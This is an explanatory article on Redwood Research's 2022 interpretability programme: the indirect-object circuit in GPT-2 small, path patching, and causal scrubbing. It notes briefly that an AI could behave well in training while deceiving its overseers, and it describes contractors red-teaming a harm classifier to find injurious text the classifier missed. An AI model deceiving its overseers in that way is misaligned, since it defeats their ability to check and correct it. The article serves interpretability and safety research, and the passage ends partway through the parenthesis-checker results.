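# Redwood Research's 2022 interpretability programme and the standardization on GPT-2 small

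## Redwood Research, GPT-2 small and the study of circuits in 2022

Mechanistic interpretability researchers examine the numbers and operations inside a trained neural network to work out which algorithms it has learned. In 2022 Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory in Berkeley, California, began doing this with language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of a text. Its researchers picked particular behaviors and tried to explain, part by part, how a model produces each one. In their best-known result, they found 26 internal parts of GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019, that are mainly responsible for completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Redwood also devised a test for such explanations and ran a research sprint to produce more of them. Meanwhile Neel Nanda, an independent researcher who had left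 the AI company Anthropic, wrote a free software library that made these experiments easy to run, and published long lists of open problems. These efforts drew many researchers to GPT-2 small.

### Redwood's turn to interpretability

Redwood began in 2021 to do "applied alignment research", which meant taking ideas for making AI systems do what their developers intend and testing whether they work in practice. It had ten staff that October, according to *We're Redwood Research, we do applied alignment research, AMA* (Buck, 2021), a question-and-answer thread that its technical head, Buck Shlegeris, opened under his first name. By July 2022 Open Philanthropy had given Redwood more than $9.4 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given it almost $1.3 million, according to the laboratory's profile on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement.

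Redwood's first project was on adversarial training rather than circuits. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) had a language model add one sentence to a three-sentence story excerpt without anyone getting hurt. A second model, a classifier, screened the candidate sentences. Contractors then looked for sentences that described an injury but got past the classifier, and the team retrained the classifier on what they found. Retraining raised the average time contractors needed to fool the classifier, with the help of a software tool, from 13 minutes to 26. But Redwood had hoped for a system with no findable failures, and its staff later conceded that they had fallen well short and that their first announcement had been too upbeat.

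By August 2022 Redwood had about a dozen technical staff and two main teams, as Daniel Ziegler described in AXRP's podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022). His own team worked on adversarial training and the other on mechanistic interpretability. Some of the interpretability team's projects used toy tasks and others used real language models. The safety motive was that two AI systems might behave identically on every training example, one because it does the task for the right reasons and the other because it is deceiving its overseers. Testing their behavior on those examples cannot distinguish them, but Redwood hoped that a mature science of their internals could. By 2023 Redwood was moving on to other work.

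### GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all modern language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of 768 numbers. It adds a second list that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total that the model keeps for each position in the text. Every later part of the model reads from this total and adds to it.

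Twelve layers follow, and each does two things in turn. First come 12 attention heads. A head looks back from each position over the positions up to that point, assigns each of them a weight, and copies a weighted mixture of information from them into the current position. One pair of its weight matrices determines where the head looks, and another pair determines what it copies. If x is the residual stream on entering layer i, and h(i,j) is the function that head j of that layer computes, then the stream after attention is

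x + h(i,0)(x) + h(i,1)(x) + … + h(i,11)(x).

The twelve heads therefore work side by side on the same input, and their outputs add up. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then processes each position separately and adds its own result to the stream. The model has 144 heads in all. Researchers number layers and heads from zero, so head 9.6 is the seventh head of the tenth layer. A final matrix converts the stream at the last position into a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

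GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters (adjustable numbers), but sources give different totals. Redwood's writing from 2022 uses 117 million, a figure that OpenAI first published and later corrected to 124 million. The model's page on Hugging Face, the main public repository for models, has the corrected figure, which mathemakitten added in *Add note that this is the smallest version of the model*. Nanda's documentation gives 80 million, which is probably a loose count of the weight matrices in the twelve layers. Those matrices hold about 85 million numbers, and the table that assigns 768 numbers to each of 50,257 tokens adds nearly 39 million more.

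GPT-2 small was already tiny by the standards of 2022, and that was much of its appeal. Researchers could study it without special hardware, using a free account on Google Colab, a service that runs code in a browser notebook. In an early release of his library, TransformerLens, Nanda told newcomers that many important problems were within reach of "a small model in a Colab notebook". Anyone could also download the weights of GPT-2 small, whereas the strongest models of the day, such as GPT-3, ran only on their owners' servers.

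### Circuits, logit differences and ablations

Every part of a transformer reads from the residual stream and adds to it, so one can draw the model as a graph. The nodes are components such as attention heads and MLPs, and an edge runs from one component to another if the second can read what the first wrote.

An invented model with one layer, two attention heads (A and B) and no MLP can illustrate this. Its prompt describes John and Mary going to the store and ends with "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", so the sensible next word is "John". The graph's four nodes are the input, A, B and the output. Edges run from the input to each head and from each head to the output. Another edge runs directly from the input to the output, because the heads add to the stream without erasing it. Suppose that head A finds "John" and copies it to the last position, which raises the score of "John" by 3.9 relative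 to "Mary". Head B attends to punctuation and contributes 0.1, and the input contributes 0.2, so "John" leads by 4.2. Removing B reduces the lead to 4.1, while removing A reduces it to 0.3, which is little better than a coin toss. The circuit for this behavior is therefore the path from the input through A to the output, and B can be left out.

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Redwood's paper on the Mary-and-John sentences, Wang, Variengien and colleagues define a circuit this way, as a subgraph of the model that is responsible for some behavior. To see what a proposed circuit does by itself, they run the full model with everything outside the circuit switched off. Their nodes are whole components, so their definition is coarser than the one in earlier work on image models, where the nodes were meaningful directions in a network's internal space. The graphs are also much bigger than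 the one in the invented example. A head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small reads the sum of the input, 108 earlier heads and 9 earlier MLPs, so 118 edges run into it. Because heads feed other heads, switching one off can change what the later ones do, which never happens in a model with a single layer.

The "lead" in the example is the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one. Raising e (about 2.72) to this power gives the ratio of the two probabilities. On the same milk prompt, TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* records a logit difference of 4.276 for GPT-2 small, so "John" is about 72 times as probable as "Mary". If John does the giving instead, John's score minus Mary's is −2.738, so "Mary" is about 15 times as probable as "John".

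The logit difference isolates the model's choice between the two names, whereas the probability of the right name also depends on how likely other words are. Across 100,000 sentences of this kind, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, yet gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. Much of the remaining probability went to other reasonable continuations, such as "the". An intervention that raises or lowers both names' logits equally does not change the logit difference.

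Switching a component off is called ablation, or knockout. There are several ways to do it, and the same circuit can get quite different scores depending on what replaces the component's output.

- Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. In the demo notebook Nanda does this to head 0.8 on one sentence from the GPT-2 paper, and the model's prediction error, or loss, rises from 3.999 to 5.453.
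- Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over some reference set of inputs. This removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant, so a head that always outputs some name would go on signalling "a name" without signalling which one.
- Resampling ablation substitutes the output that the component produced on another input, typically one drawn at random. The replacement is then always a value that the component really does produce.

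### Why a small but real language model

When Wang and colleagues began, most circuit work either explained simple behaviors of very small models in detail or described complicated behaviors of large models in broad terms. Redwood's team wanted a detailed explanation of behavior in a model closer in size to the large ones.

Redwood's researchers chose to study GPT-2 small, accepting that it would be harder to understand than a toy model, because they thought lessons from a working language model were more likely to carry over to larger and more capable ones. They saw merit in toy models, which are much easier to study and can be understood more completely. A model trained only to check whether brackets balance, for instance, has no machinery for other tasks to get in the way. GPT-2 small learned from ordinary web text, so the machinery for any one behavior is mixed in with the machinery for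 thousands of others.

GPT-2 small's size was also a factor in the choice. The researchers wanted to learn what goes wrong as models grow, and they especially wanted evidence that the mechanistic study of large language models "wasn't doomed". This was an open question in late 2022. Redwood could fairly say that almost no interesting model behavior had been explained, even in models far smaller than frontier models. Starting with a frontier model would have meant dealing with scale before anyone had shown that the approach worked on GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads.

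Success on GPT-2 small is some evidence about larger models, but weaker evidence than the use of a real model suggests, because the team also chose which behavior to study. They wanted a crisp task with an obvious algorithm behind it, and they called this "streetlight interpretability", after the man who looks for his keys where the light is good. Shlegeris suspected that such tasks were the exception. When his colleagues looked at how a model decides between "is" and "was", they found what appeared to be a huge number of small effects and no neat mechanism. The result on names was therefore good evidence that a real language model contains some circuits that people can find and describe, but Redwood needed many more examples to say anything about how common such circuits are.

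### From spring 2022 to early 2023

Most of the public work came out within about three months, after a long stretch of preparation.

- May 2022: Redwood released its paper on adversarial training. In the same month Buck (2022), in *The case for becoming a black-box investigator of language models*, mentioned that he was working mostly with GPT-2 small, and urged others to get to know such models by close study of their behavior.
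- October 2022: Redwood asked the public to suggest further behaviors of GPT-2 small that were worth explaining. It also opened applications for REMIX, the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment. In the announcement Redwood Research planned for 30 to 50 participants and named "probably GPT-2-small" as the model they would study.
- Around 1 November 2022: Wang and colleagues released their paper on the Mary-and-John sentences, a task they named indirect object identification, or IOI. They ran the experiments on an adapted copy of Nanda's library, which then had the name EasyTransformer.
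- December 2022: Redwood published its test for explanations. As Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* summarizes the idea, an explanation implies that certain internal values can be swapped for others without changing the model's behavior, so one makes the swaps and checks. The IOI paper relies on mean ablation instead, though by the time it appeared its authors already considered causal scrubbing the more robust test.
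- December 2022 and January 2023: most REMIX participants were due in Berkeley in these months. Redwood Research describes the program as a month-long coordinated effort, with causal scrubbing as the common standard for judging the participants' explanations.
- The turn of the year: EasyTransformer became TransformerLens. Nanda also began posting the sequence of articles that make up *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. One installment covers toy language models, and another, "Looking for Circuits in the Wild", takes up the search that the IOI paper had begun.

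## The indirect object identification circuit

In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", Mary is the indirect object, meaning the person who receives something, and John is the subject, who gives it. By the end of the prompt the subject's name has come up twice and the indirect object's only once. A program could therefore find the answer without knowing anything about stores or drinks:

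1. List all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Strike out any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

Wang and colleagues found attention heads in GPT-2 small that carry out something close to this rule. They found them by working back from the model's output to the names.

### The prompts

The team wrote 15 templates, such as "Then, B and A went to the PLACE. B gave a OBJECT to". They drew the names from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from a hand-made list of 20 common words. Every word is a single token, so the tokens of any two prompts from one template line up by position. Each template also has a version that mentions the two people in the opposite order. Two of the templates describe a long argument instead of a gift, after which one person "said to" the other.

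In this section, S1 and S2 are the subject's first and second mentions, IO is the indirect object, and END is the last token of the prompt, which is always "to".

GPT-2 small's logit difference averages 3.56 over 100,000 such prompts, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one on a typical prompt. This figure and the 99.3% success rate both compare only the two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower accuracy of 79.7%, presumably because it counts an answer as right only if the model ranks the right name above every other token.

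The team also needed prompts on which the task has no answer. For these, which they named the ABC prompts, they kept the templates but put in three unrelated names, as in "Then, Mary and John went to the store. Susan gave a drink to". No name appears twice, so nothing singles out Mary or John as the recipient.

The team used ABC prompts as the reference distribution for its mean ablations. Ordinary IOI prompts all contain a repeated name, and averaging over them would have passed that information on to later heads, which is why an early version of the experiments went wrong. The team also averaged within each template separately. The eighth token might be a noun in one template and a verb in another, so a single average would have wiped out grammatical information unrelated to the task.

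### Path patching

Knocking out a head can show that it matters, but not how. Head 8.10 might push the model towards "Mary" directly, or it might do so by changing what a head in layer 9 does. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate these possibilities. It alters the signal from one head to one chosen destination and leaves alone every route that passes through another head.

An experiment needs an ordinary IOI prompt, its ABC counterpart, a sending head and a receiver. It then takes five steps:

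1. Run the model on both prompts and store the output of every head.
2. Set up another run on the IOI prompt, in which the sender has its output from the ABC prompt and all other heads keep their stored outputs from the IOI prompt.
3. Carry out this run. The MLPs recompute their outputs, and so do the layer norms, which are steps that rescale the residual stream before each component reads it. The altered signal can therefore reach the receiver through the residual stream and the MLPs, but not through another head.
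4. Record what the receiver gets in this run.
5. Run the model on the IOI prompt one last time, giving the receiver the recorded value and letting everything after it recompute as usual. Measure the logit difference.

If the logit difference falls, the connection from sender to receiver carried something the model needs for the task. The team averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

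The receiver can be the final state of the residual stream, from which the model computes its logits, or the query, key or value input of a later head. A head computes the query at the current position, and a key and a value at every position up to that point. The better a position's key matches the query, the more the head attends there and copies that position's value. Path patching can test each input separately, so it can show both that head 8.10 influences head 9.9 and that 8.10 does so by changing where 9.9 attends.

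### Name movers and negative name movers

The team began by measuring each head's direct effect on the logits, with the head as the sender and the final residual stream at END as the receiver. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 made the logit difference drop sharply. Patching 10.7 or 11.10 made it rise, so in the intact model these two heads reduce the preference for the right answer.

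Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 attend mainly to the indirect object, which gets 0.59 of their attention on average. The team guessed that these heads copy whichever name they attend to, and called them name movers. Two checks supported the guess. Over 500 prompts, the more a head attended to a name, the more its output raised that name's score (correlation above 0.81). The researchers also calculated what each head would output if it attended only to one name, and counted how often that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. This happened more than 95% of the time for all three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

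Heads 10.7 and 11.10 look much the same in these tests, but they lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers and speculated that they help the model hedge, because training heavily penalizes a language model for giving a low probability to the actual next word.

### S-inhibition heads

Name movers copy whatever they attend to, so the choice between Mary and John depends on where they attend. The name movers' keys at the indirect object were unlikely to determine this choice, because Mary's name comes early in the sentence, before anything shows which of the two people will act, and this type of transformer cannot look ahead. That left the queries at END. The argument is plausible, but the team relied on it without measuring the keys separately.

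Path patching into the name movers' queries identified four heads: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. On average, 0.51 of their attention goes to S2, the subject's second mention. When the researchers patched all four together, the name movers attended more to S1 and less to the indirect object. The researchers called them S-inhibition heads because they normally steer the name movers' attention away from the subject.

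The team considered two kinds of information that the S-inhibition heads might write to produce this effect. A token signal would amount to "avoid the name John", and a position signal to "avoid the name in that spot", whatever the name is. Both point to the same word in an ordinary prompt, so the team constructed prompts that change one signal or both. The original prompt was "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Swapping the first two names ("When John and Mary…, John gave") keeps the subject's name but moves its first mention. Changing all three names ("When John and Mary…, Mary gave") changes the subject's name but keeps its first mention in second place. Changing only the last name ("When Mary and John…, Mary gave") inverts both signals. The team ran the model on these prompts and inserted the S-inhibition heads' outputs into a run on the original prompt. They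 also tried unrelated names, which make the token signal uninformative.

The resulting logit differences were:

| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

With both signals inverted, the model prefers "John" nearly as strongly as it preferred "Mary" before. The two effects also come close to adding up. Let P be 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and let T be 1, 0 or −1 for an original, unrelated or inverted token signal. The logit difference is then approximately

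2.31 P + 0.99 T,

with an average error of 7% of the baseline. Position therefore counts for more than twice as much as the name itself. The position signal is probably relative, along the lines of "the same name occurred six tokens ago". When the team patched in outputs from prompts with longer openings, which shifted S1 and S2 by the same amount, the logit difference barely changed (3.57 against 3.56). They regarded this as slight evidence and left the exact form of the signal open.

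### Duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads

S-inhibition heads attend to S2 but write information about the position of S1, so something must already have moved that information from S1 to S2. To find what did this, the team used path patching into the values of the S-inhibition heads, and four heads stood out.

Two of them, 0.1 and 3.0, attend from S2 back to S1. These are duplicate-token heads, which find an earlier copy of the current token. The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, attend from S2 to the token after S1, which is "went" in the example. Researchers at Anthropic had described heads that behave this way in 2021 and called them induction heads. If a text contains a token A followed by B, and A later appears again, an induction head finds the earlier B and raises its score as the next token, which helps the model continue repeated text.

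An induction head can attend to the earlier B only if its position contains the information that an A came just before it. Previous-token heads put that information there by copying information about each token into the next position. The team identified heads 2.2 and 4.11 by path patching into the induction heads' keys at the token after S1.

Induction heads would normally raise the score of "went", but here the circuit uses their output as a pointer to S1 and as a sign that the subject's name has occurred twice. To test this, the team patched the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads using prompts that arranged the names differently. The logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Changing the subject's name but not its position produced less than 8% of that fall. So these early heads supply the position signal, and the token signal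 must come from somewhere else.

The team added three more heads to the circuit because they affect where the S-inhibition heads attend, through the keys at S2. Head 0.10 resembles a duplicate-token head, and heads 5.8 and 5.9 resemble induction heads. All three spread their attention widely over other tokens, and the team called them fuzzy versions of the two types.

To test whether these classes of heads behave as their names suggest outside sentences about stores, the team ran the model on 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three that attended most to the earlier copy of the current token. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five that attended most to the token after that copy, and 2.2 and 4.11 attended more than any others to the previous token. The fuzzy duplicate-token head, 0.10, did not stand out in this test, though on ordinary web text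 it does attend to the earlier mention of a repeated name.

The evidence for this part of the circuit is thinner than for the name movers. Wang and colleagues did not have time to examine the weights of the duplicate-token heads to see how they detect a match, and they did not work out how the induction heads produce a pointer.

### One sentence from start to finish

With these parts, one can trace the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" through the model in the order it computes.

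Heads 2.2 and 4.11 record at "went" that the previous token was "John". At the second "John", heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend to the first "John", while 5.5 and 6.9 attend to "went" because of that record. These last four heads write to the residual stream at the second "John", in effect marking that the name has occurred before and roughly how far back.

At the final "to", the four S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and copy information from it. This information becomes part of the name movers' queries and makes them attend less to both mentions of "John". The name movers, also at "to", attend mostly to "Mary" and copy the name, which raises its score. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 partly reverse this increase, but "Mary" still scores highest.

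In this account, the first "John" remains in the residual stream at its own position, whereas the three-step rule would remove it from a list. The S-inhibition heads only stop the name movers from attending to it. Wang and colleagues considered this use of pointers, in which heads pass on the location of information but not the information itself, one of their more interesting findings.

### Backup name movers

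Each class has several heads that do similar work, so the team worried that they had missed some. When they knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, though they had expected the model to fail.

A second round of path patching, with the name movers knocked out, showed why. Several heads that had contributed little before now wrote the correct name to the output. The negative name movers reduced support for the correct name less strongly, and one of them, 10.7, now increased it. The team identified eight heads that had an effect above 2% and were not already in another class, and called them backup name movers. They acknowledged that the 2% cutoff was arbitrary.

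Of the eight backup name mover heads, 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 behave much like ordinary name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both, and 11.2 favors the subject, which is the wrong answer. Head 9.7 attends to the subject's second mention, and the paper's main text and appendix differ on whether it copies that name or lowers its score.

The team guessed that the backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. They had not tested this. The backups can make ablation a misleading measure of importance, because removing the three heads with the largest direct effect on the answer barely changes the result.

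With the backups, the circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Where they act | What they mainly attend to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Token after S1 | S1 |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | S1 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | Token after S1 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | S2 |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | IO |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | IO |
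| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | END | Varies |

The team counted a head separately at each token position, and by that measure the circuit is 1.1% of the model's attention heads. The November 2022 preprint lists 26 heads in its appendix, but some references to the paper give 28. The abstract on the site of the 2023 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), where the paper appeared, gives 28 heads in the same number of classes. The abstract that Wang and colleagues supplied for a 2022 listing at NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, also gives 28. The higher number may therefore be left over from an earlier draft rather than the result of a recount after the preprint.

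### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The team had learned from the backup heads that a circuit could look finished and still lack parts, so they wanted numerical tests. For a circuit C, F(C) is the average logit difference on IOI prompts when every head outside C is mean-ablated. For the whole model M, F(M) is 3.56.

**Faithfulness** asks whether the circuit performs as well as the model, so the gap

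|F(M) − F(C)|

should be small. It was 0.46, or 13% of 3.56. The circuit thus keeps 87% of the model's performance.

This test is easy to pass with half an explanation. Suppose that a model contains two separate circuits that do the same job, and that it succeeds if either one works. A researcher who finds only one of them will measure perfect faithfulness. **Completeness** is meant to catch this. For every subset K of the circuit's heads, the incompleteness score

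|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

should be small, where C∖K is the circuit without K and M∖K is the model without K. In other words, the circuit and the model should go on behaving alike when one damages both in the same way. If K is the one circuit that the researcher found, then C∖K has nothing left and fails, while M∖K still has the other circuit and succeeds. The score is large and exposes the omission.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to try. The team sampled them in three ways. They picked subsets at random, and they removed whole classes such as all the name movers. Both methods gave small scores, and by these measures the circuit looked complete. Then they searched for trouble deliberately. This greedy search built up K one head at a time, each time choosing from a random handful of candidates the head whose removal made the biggest difference, and the team kept the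 sets with the worst scores. It turned up incompleteness scores as high as 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. (That the circuit also keeps 87% of the model's performance is a coincidence.)

A gap of 3.09 out of 3.56 means that, for some choice of K, the damaged circuit and the damaged model behave very differently. The search found sets of four to seven heads, each mixing several classes. One consists of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. These sets show that something is missing but not what it is, and the team did not investigate further.

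**Minimality** guards against the opposite mistake of including heads that do nothing. For every head v in the circuit, there should be some set K of other heads in the circuit such that

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

is large. That is, removing v should matter in at least one situation, even if other heads cover for it in the rest. (The formula in the body of the paper lacks one K, apparently through a misprint, and the scores follow the version above.) Head 8.10 passes comfortably. With the other three S-inhibition heads gone, the circuit scores 1.01, and with 8.10 gone as well it scores 0.24. Heads 9.0 and 11.9 only just pass, since the removal of either lowers the score from 0.45 to 0.41.

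Each of the 26 heads changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. This is a lenient standard, because the team could choose a favorable K for each head and the score ignores the direction of the change. For example, after 9.9 and 10.0 are removed, removing 9.6 raises the circuit's logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, yet 9.6 still passes. The minimality figures are also hard to reconcile with the faithfulness result. They start from a logit difference of 2.62 for the intact circuit, but the faithfulness gap of 0.46 implies about 3.10.

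To have a baseline for these scores, the team built a "naive" circuit of 13 heads that left out the backups, negative name movers and fuzzy heads. It was half the size of the full circuit and more faithful, with a gap of only 0.1. But tests with random subsets and whole-class knockouts, which the full circuit had passed, quickly showed that the naive one was incomplete. The greedy search was about equally effective against both circuits.

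The naive circuit leaves out both heads that help the right answer and heads that hurt it, and these omissions may partly cancel. A circuit can therefore score well on faithfulness, which compares average logit differences, because its errors offset each other, and adding true parts of the mechanism can lower its score. The case for the 26-head circuit rests more on completeness, where it beat the naive circuit on two kinds of test but failed the hardest one. Redwood later tested the circuit with causal scrubbing, a stricter method, and it scored lower than its 87% faithfulness would suggest.

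### Prompts that defeat the rule

The team used its understanding of the circuit to predict when the model would fail. The circuit identifies Mary as the name that occurs once, so a second mention of Mary should cause errors. To test this, the team inserted a short, irrelevant sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two parts of the prompt. GPT-2 small then ranked the wrong name above the correct one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%, and the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23.

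To test whether any extra sentence would hurt the model's performance, the team inserted the same sentences with the subject's name in them, so that John appeared three times and Mary once. The model did slightly better than on the original prompts, with a logit difference of 3.64 and the wrong name ahead only 0.4% of the time. The drop in performance therefore came from repeating the indirect object's name.

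This is good evidence that counting repetitions is part of what the model does, but weaker evidence for the 26 heads in particular. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that someone could have found such simple prompts without knowing the circuit, given enough effort, although knowing it let one of them find the prompts in about an hour. The circuit also does not explain everything that happens on these prompts. When both names are duplicated, the three-step rule eliminates both and leaves no answer, yet GPT-2 small still preferred the right name more than three times out of four. The S-inhibition heads attended to both the second "Mary" and the second "John", a pattern the team had not seen in the IOI or ABC prompts and did not analyze.

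### Outside the circuit

The circuit consists only of attention heads. They were a sensible place to begin because the task depends on moving information between positions, which MLPs cannot do. But the MLPs and layer norms remained intact throughout, so every test of the circuit included all twelve MLPs along with its 26 heads.

Knocking out the first layer's MLP alone turned the logit difference negative, so that the model preferred the wrong name. Knocking out any other single MLP did little, but knocking out all eleven others together lowered the logit difference to −1.1. The later MLPs therefore help with the task collectively, and perhaps each can compensate for the loss of others, as the backup name movers do. The team did not investigate what the later MLPs contribute. They also could not fully explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to S2, and a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium,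 the next model up in size, suggested a more complicated arrangement there.

The paper's early drafts claimed more than the evidence supported. The ICLR organizers said the reviewers' two main complaints were that the discussion of limitations was too thin and that several claims were overstated or lacked support. They asked for a more critical account of the limitations and for changes to the wording throughout. One reviewer objected to the definition of the task, because the draft described GPT-2 small as completing the sentence with "Mary", while the experiments measured only whether "Mary" scored higher than "John". The paper explains how the model chooses between the two names, but gives little explanation of why it expects a name at that point in the sentence.

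The same reviewer questioned using an average logit difference to compare the circuit with the model. F(C) is an average over all prompts, so a circuit that overshoots on half of them and undershoots on the other half can match the model's score while being wrong on every prompt. Averaging the absolute error on each prompt would prevent this, and the circuit does markedly worse by that measure. This matters in practice because the model's own logit difference varies a lot between prompts, with a standard deviation of about 40% of the mean. The team had no good explanation for the variation, but suspected that GPT-2 small uses slightly different circuits for different templates and that theirs was the one most active across all 15.

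## Causal scrubbing, Redwood's test for explanations

The three tests that Wang and colleagues applied to the IOI circuit (faithfulness, completeness and minimality) assess which heads belong to it but do not assess what the heads do. Relabeling the S-inhibition heads as verb detectors would not change the scores. The evidence for the labels came from separate experiments that Wang and colleagues designed by hand for each class of head. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2022) observed in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* that ablation studies in general are suited to claims about which components matter, but not to claims about what information each component processes.

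That paper described an early version of Redwood's remedy. The team wanted something like property-based testing, in which a programmer states a rule that a program should obey and a computer generates cases that might break the rule. In causal scrubbing, a researcher states an explanation precisely enough for a computer to work out which internal values should be interchangeable if the explanation is true. The computer then swaps all of them at once, and the researcher measures how much of the model's performance remains.

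### Hypotheses as pairs of graphs

Redwood Research starts from a dataset and a function f whose average over that dataset needs explaining. Usually f(x) is the model's loss on example x. A hypothesis about f has three parts:

- G, a graph of the model's actual computation. Researchers may redraw it, for instance by splitting a head's output into a sum of two terms, as long as it still gives the same result on every input.
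- I, a simpler graph whose nodes compute features that a person can understand.
- c, a correspondence that pairs each node of I with a different node of G. Wherever I has an edge, G must have the matching edge.

If the hypothesis is right, any part of G without a counterpart in I is irrelevant to the behavior.

Redwood illustrates causal scrubbing with a small network that receives three numbers and should answer "yes" if either of the first two is above 3. Components A, B and C each read the numbers, D combines their outputs into an answer, and a last node compares this answer with the correct label to compute the loss. A researcher proposes that A checks whether the first number is above 3, B checks the second, and D answers "yes" if either check succeeds. Under this hypothesis, C and the third number contribute nothing.

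Two kinds of swap should then be harmless. First, A's outputs on (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) can replace each other, because the first number is above 3 in both. Second, C's output can come from any input, as can the second and third numbers that A receives.

The researcher does not have to say which activation pattern in A stands for "yes". The test checks only the weaker claim that A's outputs are interchangeable between inputs with the same answer, so some wrong hypotheses can pass.

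### One pass of the algorithm

Causal scrubbing makes every swap that the hypothesis permits, working backwards from the output. Take (5, 6, 7) as the reference input, with the label "yes". One pass might go like this:

1. The loss node needs an answer from D. The correct answer for the reference input is "yes", so the algorithm draws another "yes" input from the dataset, say (1, 9, 2).
2. D needs an output from A. In (1, 9, 2) the first number is not above 3, so the algorithm draws an input with the same property, say (0, 4, 8).
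3. D also needs an output from B. In (1, 9, 2) the second number is above 3, so the algorithm draws another such input, say (2, 7, 5).
4. C supposedly does nothing, so its output comes from a completely random input.
5. A runs on the 0 from (0, 4, 8), with its second and third numbers taken from another random input. B runs on the 7 from (2, 7, 5), again with random numbers in the other places.
6. D combines these outputs, and the loss node compares the result with the reference label.

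The numbers 5, 6 and 7 don't reach the network in this pass, so only the reference input's label remains. If the hypothesis is right, A's output still means "no" and B's still means "yes", so D outputs "yes" and the loss is as low as before. Researchers repeat this for many reference inputs and average the losses.

In a larger model, one component may feed several later ones. Causal scrubbing then samples separately for each path from the output back to the input, as if the graph were a tree with a separate copy of the input at the end of each branch. The one exception is that all the irrelevant inputs to a given node come from the same random example. Otherwise, the score would depend on whether researchers drew an attention layer as one node or as one node per head. The number of paths, and therefore the computing time, can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis. Redwood knew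 of this problem and tried several fixes.

### Loss recovered

To convert the scrubbed loss into a score, Redwood compares it with two other losses. L(model) is the loss of the intact model. L(shuffled) is the loss after someone randomly reassigns the model's outputs to different examples, so that outputs and labels have nothing to do with each other. Then

loss recovered = 100% × (L(shuffled) − L(scrubbed)) / (L(shuffled) − L(model)).

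A hypothesis scores 100% if its swaps leave the model's performance unchanged, and 0% if they make the model no better than shuffling. The score can also exceed 100% or fall below zero, so it is not strictly a fraction.

Suppose the three inputs are digits from 0 to 9, all equally likely, and the loss is the share of wrong answers. The network always answers correctly, so L(model) is 0. The correct answer is "yes" for 84% of inputs, so shuffled outputs disagree with the labels 26.9% of the time. The hypothesis above recovers 100% of the loss. If a researcher overlooks B and proposes that only the first number matters, scrubbing takes B's output from a random input. The scrubbed network then answers wrongly 19.2% of the time, and the hypothesis recovers 29%.

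An empty hypothesis can also score 100%. The hypothesis that the network merely computes its output from its input, and that every detail may matter, permits no swaps, so performance does not drop. A score therefore means little unless we also know how specific the hypothesis is.

### A parenthesis checker

Redwood published two applications of causal scrubbing in December 2022, neither of which used GPT-2 small. One used a transformer with three layers of two heads each, which classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. A string is balanced if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and no closing parenthesis comes before the one it should close. Redwood had already worked out by hand roughly how the network does this, and used causal scrubbing to test increasingly detailed versions of that explanation.

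| What the hypothesis specifies | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 check that the counts are equal and that the string starts with an opening parenthesis. Head 2.1 checks the order. | 93% |
| The same, and how heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information: head 0.0 writes the proportion of opening parentheses at the first parenthesis, and they read it there | 88% |
| The first row, and how head 2.1 gets its information: it combines a separate check at every position | 84% |
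| All of these claims together | 72% |

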